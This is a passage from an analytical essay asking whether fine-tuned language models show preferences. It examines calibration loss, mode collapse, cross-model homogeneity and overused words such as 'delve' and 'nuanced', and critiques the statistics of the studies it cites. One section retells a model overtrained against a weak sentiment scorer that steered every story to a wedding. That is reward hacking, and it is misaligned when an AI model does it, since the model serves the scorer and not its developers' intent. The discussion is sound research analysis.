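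The base model can come from a different company. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using Google's Gemma-3-12B instead cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Using another company's base model is riskier for the departure criterion, because differences between the two companies' training data would also show up as departures.

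Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment whose result looks more like a preference. Fine-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. Uniform sharpening doesn't obviously explain this difference. But people also defend what they have just said, so the same prompts would have to be tested on a base model to show how much of the effect is imitation of people.

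### Training calibration back in

According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), calibration does not emerge from a reward for correct answers and needs training of its own. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one method, in which the model states its confidence with each answer and a penalty is subtracted from the reward. If the penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average by stating 100% and 0.24 by stating 60%.

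Ma and colleagues found that this mixed reward reduced accuracy. They argue that in an overconfident model, weight changes that improve accuracy also tend to raise confidence, while those that improve calibration lower it. They therefore rewarded the answer tokens only for being right and the stated-confidence tokens only for matching the model's success rate. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the error in stated confidence was then 0.128 and accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 0.372 and 57.4% after ordinary reward training.

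This corrects the confidence the model states, but the reward for being right can still concentrate its answers. The model could state a calibrated 60% confidence while giving the same answer in all 50 samples. The departure criterion would still detect that concentration because it uses output probabilities.

Yu and colleagues instead changed the answers, by rewarding right samples for agreeing with the other samples and wrong ones for disagreeing. The average error fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for their Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. But people often give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception, so a model trained to vary its wrong answers may become better calibrated by moving away from human text.

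A model can also match its training data and still do badly against an answer key. If 80% of writers repeat a popular myth, a perfect predictor of their text will repeat it with 80% confidence and be wrong. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Because the departure criterion concerns agreement with the data rather than with the facts, a model can fail either test while passing the other.

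### Base models that reason step by step

The Qwen3 results pose a more direct problem for treating lost calibration as a sign of preference. Changing only the prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised the base models' calibration error from about 0.02–0.03 when they answered immediately to 0.20–0.23 when they wrote out their reasoning first.

These base models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but won only a weak plurality. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. About 60% of its solutions will reach the right answer (0.95¹⁰), and the rest will reach many different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one on nearly every question, so the model has about 60% confidence and nearly 100% accuracy.

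Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in step-by-step responses, because their theory requires that a model can predict, before it starts responding, how likely it is to reach each answer. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone, using five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of response. The add-on predicted poorly in the step-by-step cases, which were also badly calibrated.

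This underconfidence would count as a systematic departure. Published solutions to school problems presumably almost always end in the right answer. If the model reaches the right answer 60% of the time, right answers have a departure of about −0.51 nats and wrong answers have a large positive one, on problem after problem. Applied literally, the criterion implies that the base model prefers wrong answers, though it is only making mistakes.

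How reasoning affects calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take both images and text, reasoning usually worsened calibration when confidence was measured by token probabilities, but improved it in all 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. A likely reason for the worse results with token probabilities is that a model that has just written "so x = 12" is almost certain to answer 12, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on problems designed to mislead, longer reasoning can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy.

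Using the base model as the reference, under the same prompt, removes the false positive, because a model can't depart from itself. But calibration error still isn't a good measure of preference. When they reasoned step by step, the fine-tuned Qwen3 models had errors of 0.10 to 0.15, smaller than those of their base models. Ranking the models by calibration error would therefore attribute stronger preferences to the base models, which had never been trained with rewards.

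## Loss of variety in fine-tuned models

Calibration only makes sense for questions with right answers. A request for a joke, a story or a random number has many acceptable replies, so researchers look instead at how much a model's replies vary. Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same reply every time, while their base models give many different ones. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It is a departure from the base model, but a drop in variety alone doesn't show which replies became more common. Whether it is evidence of a preference depends on which replies those are and why the model converged on them.

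### A favorite number and a string of weddings

The term "mode collapse" became common for language models after *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. In the post, janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42. The fine-tuned model text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, and its ranking of the other numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

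People are bad at making up random numbers, so a model might favor some numbers just because it predicts what people would say. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. With these prompts, text-davinci-002 favored the highest number. This bias depended heavily on the prompt. It mostly disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python session, where text-davinci-002 spread its answers more evenly than davinci did.

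A single temperature adjustment corrects much of the overconfidence on factual questions, but it did not restore variety when janus tried it on text-davinci-002. The model kept answering the question "Are bugs real?" by saying that there is no one answer. Its replies changed little at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

The post also retells a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. His team had accidentally overtrained a model to write text that a second model scored as positive in sentiment. The model's stories ended up at a wedding party, whatever opening it was given from a fiction dataset. The plot usually led there sensibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

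By the departure criterion this is a clear preference for weddings, since the same feature appeared across a wide range of prompts. The section break looks like compensation, because the model used it to reach a wedding when the plot didn't lead to one. But the evidence is a secondhand report of one instance, with no comparison to the base model's continuations of the same openings. Christiano gives a mundane explanation, that the sentiment scorer was probably weak and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score however the story began.

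janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human ratings for both cases, then learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way, and added a correction to the post. OpenAI had trained it to imitate highly rated samples. In March 2023 a follow-up post tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train by reinforcement learning, and that model did not settle on 97. Over four prompts, the follow-up found no consistent difference in spread between the base model and the two fine-tuned ones. Four prompts are not many. One reader also objected that the spread over single tokens is the wrong thing to measure, since stories that all end in a wedding can vary as much as any others from one word to the next.

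### Reviews, programs and stories

Later studies measured variety in features of whole texts. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models' output with human writing that was probably in the models' training data. They took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review positive or negative. They then counted the books whose average sentiment was above 0.95, which with ten reviews or fewer means that every review was positive.

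| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Positive reviews, if all books were alike |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned by imitation | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-chat, fine-tuned on human ratings | 82.1% | 98% |

The last column is the tenth root of the share of books, which is a rough conversion. By that measure, the odds of praise are about 16 times higher in Llama-2-chat than in its base model, so λ is about 2.8. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every book had only positive reviews.

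The same study found a kind of narrowing that most users would welcome. On 100 programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote correct programs more than twice as often as the average human, and their correct programs used a narrower range of algorithms.

This evidence does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* includes models trained by reward directly from the base model, with no imitation stage. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, while the two lines of models that began with imitation kept 38% and 34%. Narrow imitation data seems to have caused much of the loss, since the line that lost the most variety during imitation had copied the reasoning of just two other models.

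Variety of wording and variety of content can also move in opposite directions. When the Think model from that study wrote stories, its score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model used as a judge chose the fine-tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only by reward kept almost all of their variety on this task, but their stories were chosen in only about half of their comparisons. Loss of variety also causes problems for developers. According to *PRISM* (2026), training by reward stalls when a model keeps submitting versions of one solution, because it rarely finds a better one.

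### The same replies from different companies

A departure is stronger evidence of a preference when it recurs in separate training runs, and models from different companies resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 replies per request. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most replies were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

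Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired replies, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Some of the gap between them and replies to the same request therefore reflects a shared topic. People asked for a metaphor about time would often mention rivers too. A fair baseline is human answers to the same requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses this baseline to judge 23 open models in 13 languages.

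*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that models share ideas much more than phrasing or formatting. Its similarity score approaches 1 when replies from two models differ about as little as two replies from the same model. The score was 0.905 for overall meaning, but only 0.341 for overlap in exact wording and 0.364 for the use of bold and similar emphasis.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training runs may not be independent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on other models' output. A metaphor could then spread from one model to the rest by imitation.

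### When one reply is best

In a comment on janus's post, Christiano argued that low variety is often correct behavior. If a user asks whether something is true and the model is 80% sure, it should reply "probably" every time rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest, because each user sees only one sample.

Some of the measured loss fits this argument. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured variety again among correct replies only, to see how much of the loss came from having fewer wrong ones. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from the model making fewer mistakes. But on a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained, which means the correct replies had become more alike.

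Book reviews fit the argument less well. A model that always wrote the most representative review would praise popular books and criticize unpopular ones. The books' average positivity ranged from zero to one on Goodreads, but was mostly above 0.85 in Llama-2-chat's reviews. The model may not know how readers received an obscure book, but that should not lead it to praise nearly every book. The reviews therefore depart from the training data consistently toward praise, in addition to losing variety.

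The random number is an even harder case for Christiano's argument, because a reply can express uncertainty with the word "probably", but no single number can show that all numbers were equally likely. Christiano recognized this and blamed scoring replies one at a time, which cannot reward a good spread of replies. He thought training could eventually reach a sensible random strategy but might take orders of magnitude more ratings.

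This explanation is incomplete. If every number earns the same reward, the best model under a KL penalty keeps the base model's spread, so something must favor one number. Ansari found that gemma-3-4b almost always answers 17, and the log odds of 17 are about 11 nats higher than in the base model. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the reward for 17 would have to be 1.1 higher than for other numbers, and it is hard to see why any rater would have favored it so much. With a weak penalty or none, a tiny difference in reward is enough, and that could arise by chance. Training reinforces only the answers that the model happens to write, so a number with a small early lead can pull further ahead.

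Christiano also guessed that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to stick to the answer it already finds most likely. This seems right for small ranges. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that 7 was already the base model's most common choice from 0 to 10, and that fine-tuning exaggerated this. But on the range from 1 to 30, the base and fine-tuned models had the same most likely number in only three of Ansari's 15 pairs. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, 0.178, while its fine-tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. The base and fine-tuned models received differently formatted prompts, which could explain some of the twelve mismatches but probably not all of them.

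Christiano's first argument explains more if we suppose that the best single reply is the number that *looks* most random. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who proposed that people asked for a number try to seem spontaneous and therefore avoid the ends of the range. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number between them. Fine-tuned models almost never chose them and also avoided round numbers. A rater who sees a single reply might well find 17 more convincing than 1 or 20. This would explain which numbers models avoid, but not why one model settles on 17, another on 15 and a third on 14.

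The particular answer a model favors is therefore a poor candidate for a preference, even though the model departs enormously from its training data. The favorite varies between models and prompts. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* found that it also varies with the language of the prompt, although some of a model's favorites persist across languages.

Banning a model's most common answer gives an unclear result. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of replies. When they added "Do not pick 42", they got 37 in 52% of replies. If 37 had made up about 11% of the original replies, removing 42 would raise its share to 52% without changing the relative odds of the remaining numbers. Only a lower starting share would show that the ban had changed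 those odds. Even then, switching from one arbitrary number to another would not be compensation, because picking 37 does not bring the model any closer to 42.

### Raters who like typical text

One influential account traces mode collapse to the people who rate the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the base model's log probability as the measure of how typical a reply is, and write the reward as

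r(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

plus a noise term, where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies are equally good, the quality term cancels and only p(y)^γ remains. Whenever α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the fine-tuned model sharpens the base model's probabilities as a low temperature would. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. Three equally good stories with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 would then get about 0.004, 0.11 and 0.89. Even a weak preference for typical text can therefore make one story dominate if the penalty for departing from the base model is also small.

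To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole replies. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so raters may have favored the more typical answer because it was easier to follow.

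The account is incomplete, because variety falls before any rater is involved. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of the Tulu 3 models, on a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common. The base model scored 45.4%. Imitation training lowered this to 20.8%, and training on preference pairs then lowered it to 10.8%, so about 70% of the loss came from imitation. Sharpening also predicts that the base model's most likely answer will remain the most likely after fine-tuning, which fits the number 7 but not most of Ansari's pairs.

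Where typicality bias does occur, it resembles overconfidence, because the favored content changes with every request. One could call the bias a preference for the typical, inherited from the raters, but it is not evidence that the model likes any particular joke or metaphor.

### Asking for the whole range

Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple method, which they call verbalized sampling, restores much of the variety. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Five separate requests for one joke had produced the same joke each time, but a single request for five produced five different jokes. The idea is that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, but the typical reply to a request for five jokes is a varied list.

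Asked directly to name a US state, a model said California 95% of the time and Texas almost all the rest. Verbalized sampling instead asks a model to state probabilities for its answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 did this for the states, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large body of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In poems written by Tulu after training on preference pairs, verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for direct requests. *Verbalized Sampling*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests in creative writing.

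Variety is restored mostly by asking for several answers at once, and the probabilities themselves may matter little. Human judges rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and gave 1.83 to jokes from direct requests, 2.93 to jokes from a plain list and 3.01 to jokes listed with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for a plain list, or worse. When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities.

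Jang and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to state a distribution and its ability to follow it. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. Swapping the two percentages made it answer B. Over five such tasks, the average error, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, was at least 0.43 when the model gave one answer per reply. It was 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single reply. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and raising the temperature would not have helped. On some tasks, the log probabilities of the top two answers differed by 14 nats. A 70/30 split needs a difference of 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17.

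The survey results are better evidence of what the model knows, because it had to supply the distribution itself rather than describe one given in the prompt. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, GPT-4o's direct estimate of how people had answered was off by 0.22. When it answered as 100 different imagined respondents, the pooled result was off by 0.46. Given the same respondent and question 50 times, it returned the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

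The gap comes from instruction tuning, not from further training in general. Jang and colleagues found that in three model families, the fine-tuned versions missed the targets by more than their base models did. One of the three, Mistral, was fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on much more text, missed by 0.17, close to its base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version missed by 0.54.

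So most of the narrowing comes from how a model replies when asked for one answer, not from what it has learned. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that changing how a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but it tested this by suppressing the models' written reasoning, not by asking for a list. Judging by the poems, asking for a list recovers much of the variety, though a third of it stayed lost.

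This removes one rival explanation for the departure from the training data, which is that the model forgot the alternatives. But it also weakens the case that the model prefers the particular output it collapses onto. If a model preferred 42, or the joke about the mugged coffee, that preference should still show when the request changes form. Instead, the model gives other jokes as soon as the user asks for five, with no sign of resistance. If the test used only requests for a single joke, the plain departure criterion would count the repeated joke as a preference, so the prompts need to vary in form as well as in subject.

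The praise in the book reviews is less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told Llama-2-chat to write as various named people, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82% to 58%, still far above the 2.8% on Goodreads. A stricter test would be to ask the model what share of a book's reviews were negative and compare its estimate with the reviews it writes. If it estimated 30% but wrote only positive reviews, neither ignorance of readers' opinions nor a general loss of variety would explain the difference.

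## Overused words in base and fine-tuned models

A chat model that always answers 42 gives other numbers when the request changes form, but some of its vocabulary is harder to change. By early 2024, readers had noticed that "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" were appearing more often in scientific abstracts. Linguists have since counted which words chat models overuse and investigated why. Words suit the departure criterion well because anyone can count them without a classifier.

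### Llama before and after fine-tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.2-3B Base with its fine-tuned version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct. They took 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, all from 2020, before chat models were in wide use. They cut each abstract in half and had both models continue the first half under the same prompt. They then used GPT-4o to remove any commentary the models had added, which left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

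Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct also used 813 of the 814 words significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts, so for these words it hardly matters whether Instruct is compared with the base model or with human text.

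### What a rate of 0.6 per million means

In a corpus of this size, 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences. The published percentages are consistent with a single use of "nuanced" in Base and 91 in Instruct. One more use in Base would have lowered the ratio from 84 to 42, and with no uses the ratio would have been undefined.

Most of the published list has this problem, since 14 of the 19 words in the table have a rate in Base that corresponds to a single use. Ranking by ratio brings such words to the top, because a Base count that is low by luck makes the ratio large. Some of the 14 are plausible habits of style, such as "necessitate". Others, such as "theanine" (a compound in tea) and "radar", look like the subjects of particular papers. Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts in their sample discussed radar, and that Instruct's output stayed on the subject while Base's did not.

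*Antislop* (2025) reports much larger ratios for Google's gemma-3-12b, which used some patterns in fiction up to 85,000 times as often as human writers. A ratio that large depends heavily on how rare the pattern is in the human corpus, and counts of rare patterns are the least reliable.

A better report would start with the counts. The two models used "nuanced" 92 times in total. If they used it at the same rate, about 48% of those uses should have come from Base, but only one did. The binomial 95% confidence interval for Base's true share is 0.03% to 5.9%, which corresponds to the fine-tuned model using the word 15 to 3,400 times as often as Base.

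| Word | Uses in Base | Uses in Instruct | Ratio | 95% interval | Smoothed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 1 | 91 | 84 | 15 to 3,400 | 57 |
| underscore | 7 | 221 | 29 | 14 to 74 | 27 |
| radar | 1 | 29 | 27 | 4.5 to 1,100 | 18 |

The ratio for "nuanced" is almost three times the ratio for "underscore", but their lower limits are nearly the same, so the data don't show which word fine-tuning increased more. The last column gives the ratios after adding half a use to every count (Jeffreys smoothing). This makes ratios based on very few uses less extreme and keeps the ratio finite even when a count is zero.

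The interval for "radar" also excludes 1, even though the word reflects subject matter. The calculation treats all 29 uses as independent, but they aren't if they came from a few abstracts. If they came from four, repeatedly drawing new samples of 9,853 abstracts from the original set would give about 7 to 58 uses of "radar". If the 91 uses of "nuanced" came from 91 different abstracts, the same procedure would give about 72 to 110. Resampling whole abstracts therefore shows which words depend on a handful of texts.

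*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) took several of these precautions when comparing GPT-4.1-mini with human news text. It counted a word at most once per continuation, applied Jeffreys smoothing, and gave no score to words that appeared in fewer than 20 of the model's continuations. Reruns with other random seeds ranked the words almost identically (correlation 0.96). "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 English continuations by the model and in 16 by people, a ratio of over 300, which sampling error could not plausibly explain.

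Another safeguard is to compare a whole list of words with lists chosen at random. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse across 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, use of these words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, the largest rise was about 7%.

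### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward suspected that Llama overused these words because it had been trained on human ratings, so they tested whether raters like the words. For each of 50 papers, they had Instruct write 500 abstracts from keywords. They dropped abstracts that were the wrong length or contained notorious words such as "realm". They then scored each of the remaining 8,710 by adding up the percentage increases of the words it contained. For 30 of the papers, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

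The study recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Nearly half were excluded because they failed the attention checks, rated too fast or finished too few items. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants favored the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, even though they cover only 30 pairs and each participant rated up to 20. The study also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its reported z = 33.2 compares the result with 0% rather than the relevant 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, with a 95% interval of roughly 49.3% to 55.5%.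 The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters in general would prefer such words.

The fragile ratios also affected which abstracts the participants saw. Each use of "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, while the high-scoring abstracts averaged only 7.2. A word that Base happened to use once could therefore determine which abstract went into a pair. Participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs, so if anything they disliked the word.

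### The earlier study of "delve"

Juzek and Ward's earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had a similar result. It identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024, with no scientific development or world event to explain the increase. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ordinary training text probably doesn't explain the overuse. Data from a collection of regional varieties of English didn't support the popular theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English.

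The 2024 study also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the abstracts. The base version predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's about equally well. The chat version predicted ChatGPT's clearly better, which points to fine-tuning as the source of the overused words, though any other feature of ChatGPT's style could also explain the difference.

In the rating test, 201 participants from India compared abstracts with and without the words. The 607 relevant ratings showed no significant preference overall. Participants disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence and showed a slight, nonsignificant preference for the words in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. They also point out that forcing the words into an abstract can make it worse.

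Both experiments are therefore limited by their timing, because participants who have learned to recognize a word as a sign of machine writing can't show how raters reacted to it before it became notorious.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. Meta trained Llama 3 on preference pairs with DPO, whose loss is lowest when the relative probability of the preferred version has grown by a factor equal to the odds that raters prefer it, raised to the power 1/β:

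| Raters who favor the version with the word | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 60% | 58 | 3,300 |

The first column of factors is realistic. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, uses β = 0.1. At that value, a factor of 84 would require about 61% of raters to favor "nuanced". The measured 52.4% gives a factor of only 2.6, and each word's share of that would be smaller because the abstracts differed in several words at once. The mechanism works, but the preference in this experiment is too weak to produce the shift in Llama unless the real raters had a stronger preference or something else contributed. Raters' liking for typical text can't make up the difference, since it would favor words that the base model already uses often.

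Raters who compare answers one pair at a time may also miss the drawback of a repeated phrase, because they don't see it often enough to be annoyed by it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about "rather than", which was about seven times as frequent in language processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. One such contrast can make a single answer look careful, but readers get annoyed when they meet it for the eighth time in a paper.

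### Which stage of training is responsible

Llama's Base and Instruct versions differ by several kinds of training. Juzek and Ward attribute the shift mainly to ratings because nobody had linked the other kinds to word overuse. Work from 2026 weakens that assumption. Much of it uses OLMo and Tulu 3, two model families whose developers published the training data and a checkpoint after each stage.

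Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 valid attempts. After imitation training, it gave "serendipity" 14% of the time, more often than any other word. Training on preference pairs then reduced the share to 7%, and training by reward reduced it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million imitation examples, so a few examples may be enough to create a favorite. In some of those examples, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity".

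Across 96 categories such as trees and tools, imitation also moved the model furthest toward the answers that other models give. Part of that shift is just learning to answer a question with one word, so Parikh also compared OLMo's probabilities for about six popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. Imitation did not raise that figure, though it concentrated more probability on the top answer. "Serendipity" seems to be an exception that the model learned to favor from the fine-tuning data.

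*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the overuse of a phrase in prose, rather than the choice of a single word. It counted a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y" in answers from 12 checkpoints of five open model families. The construction became more frequent after imitation training in all five families, and again after training on preference pairs in the two that had published such a checkpoint. In those two families' preference data, the share of answers with the construction was higher among chosen answers than rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tulu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

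The effect was small, however. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers and 2.4 to 8.7 for five commercial models. Fine-tuning thus made most of the open models use the construction more often than their base models did, but still less often than human writers. Whether these models overuse it therefore depends on which reference is chosen. The human rate is based on only 38 occurrences, in answers to different prompts.

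In English, Zamaraeva and colleagues found no comparable rise. They had Tulu 3 8B write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and it used "rather than" no more often at the end of training than after imitation. However, the first drafts from each stage contained fewer than 30 uses, so they could have missed a moderate change. GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper, about 18 times as often as the human-written originals from 2019.

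These results make imitation a likely contributor, but they don't rule out the raters as a cause. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the imitation data for OLMo 3's Instruct model came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If raters caused a habit in those models, OLMo could learn it by imitating their output. The open models also show the habits much more weakly than the commercial ones, whose training data outsiders can't examine.

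### Whose preference it is

Human raters may not be responsible for the words OLMo 3 overuses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. GPT models judged another 125,000. A word that the large Qwen model uses more often than the small one can therefore become more common in OLMo 3 even if no person preferred it.

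The training method alone can produce a favorite word. *ECHO* (2026) reports that some variants of preference training collapsed onto arbitrary tokens. In one variant, the score of the fragment "Conf" rose by more than 20 nats. Standard DPO did not collapse in the same experiments. The departure from the training data is enormous, but it would be absurd to say that raters wanted "Conf", and hardly more plausible to say that the model did.

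A preference can still be the model's own even if it came from other people's choices. Ducks inherited their tastes, yet biologists attribute those tastes to the ducks. Llama's raters are no longer choosing the words when Instruct writes "nuanced" in a new abstract. The overuse also appears across thousands of prompts and in models from different companies, although the lists of overused words differ. Juzek found that the ranking for GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.85 with the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with the one for Google's Gemini.

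The best evidence that the overuse is more than a verbal habit is that it appears across languages. Verbs that mean "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among GPT-4.1-mini's 200 most overused content words in 24 of 34 languages, including Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese. A habit tied to particular English tokens would not carry over in this way. The model seems to favor the act of emphasizing, whatever the word for it. That is closer to what people usually mean by a preference, though a model that learned a press-release style in English might also use that style in Turkish.

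This overuse may not be evidence of a preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the raters wanted good abstracts, but training taught the model to use those words without teaching it to aim for a good abstract. The habit would then fail the 2023 commenter's requirement that deviations steer toward a goal, because putting "nuanced" in an abstract doesn't bring about any further result. The departure also looks much smaller when measured by its effect on prediction. Overusing "nuanced" by a factor of 84 is a departure of 4.4 nats, but it would raise the average loss by only about 0.00005 nats per word.

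Some habits also disappear on request. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when models were told not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.19 per 1,000 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero, while GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1. GPT-4.1 was not necessarily resisting the instruction, since people also find it hard to stop saying "um".

Developers can remove or replace such habits from one release to the next. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that by September 2026, three of the best-known markers of machine writing were typically no more frequent in models' output than in human text. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models favor "via" and "beyond" in paper titles. This turnover doesn't settle whether these habits are preferences, since training can change preferences too, but it suggests that little else in a model depends on which words it overuses.

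On balance, "habit" describes most of these cases better than "preference". They meet the plain departure criterion but probably not the strict version, which requires compensation. When GPT-6-sol revised its drafts of papers based on 2026 abstracts, its rate of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, and its rate of the related form "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. This resembles compensation, but nobody had told the model to avoid "rather than", and Zamaraeva and colleagues found that it seldom replaced one form with the other within a sentence.

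A proper test would forbid both Instruct and Base from using "nuanced" and count close substitutes such as "subtle" and "multifaceted". If Instruct left the idea out, the habit would concern only the word. If the substitutes increased more in Instruct than in Base, and did not increase after an equally strange ban on an unrelated word, Instruct would be favoring the idea of nuance, and the case for calling that a preference would be much stronger.

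## A verbal habit traced in a deployed system

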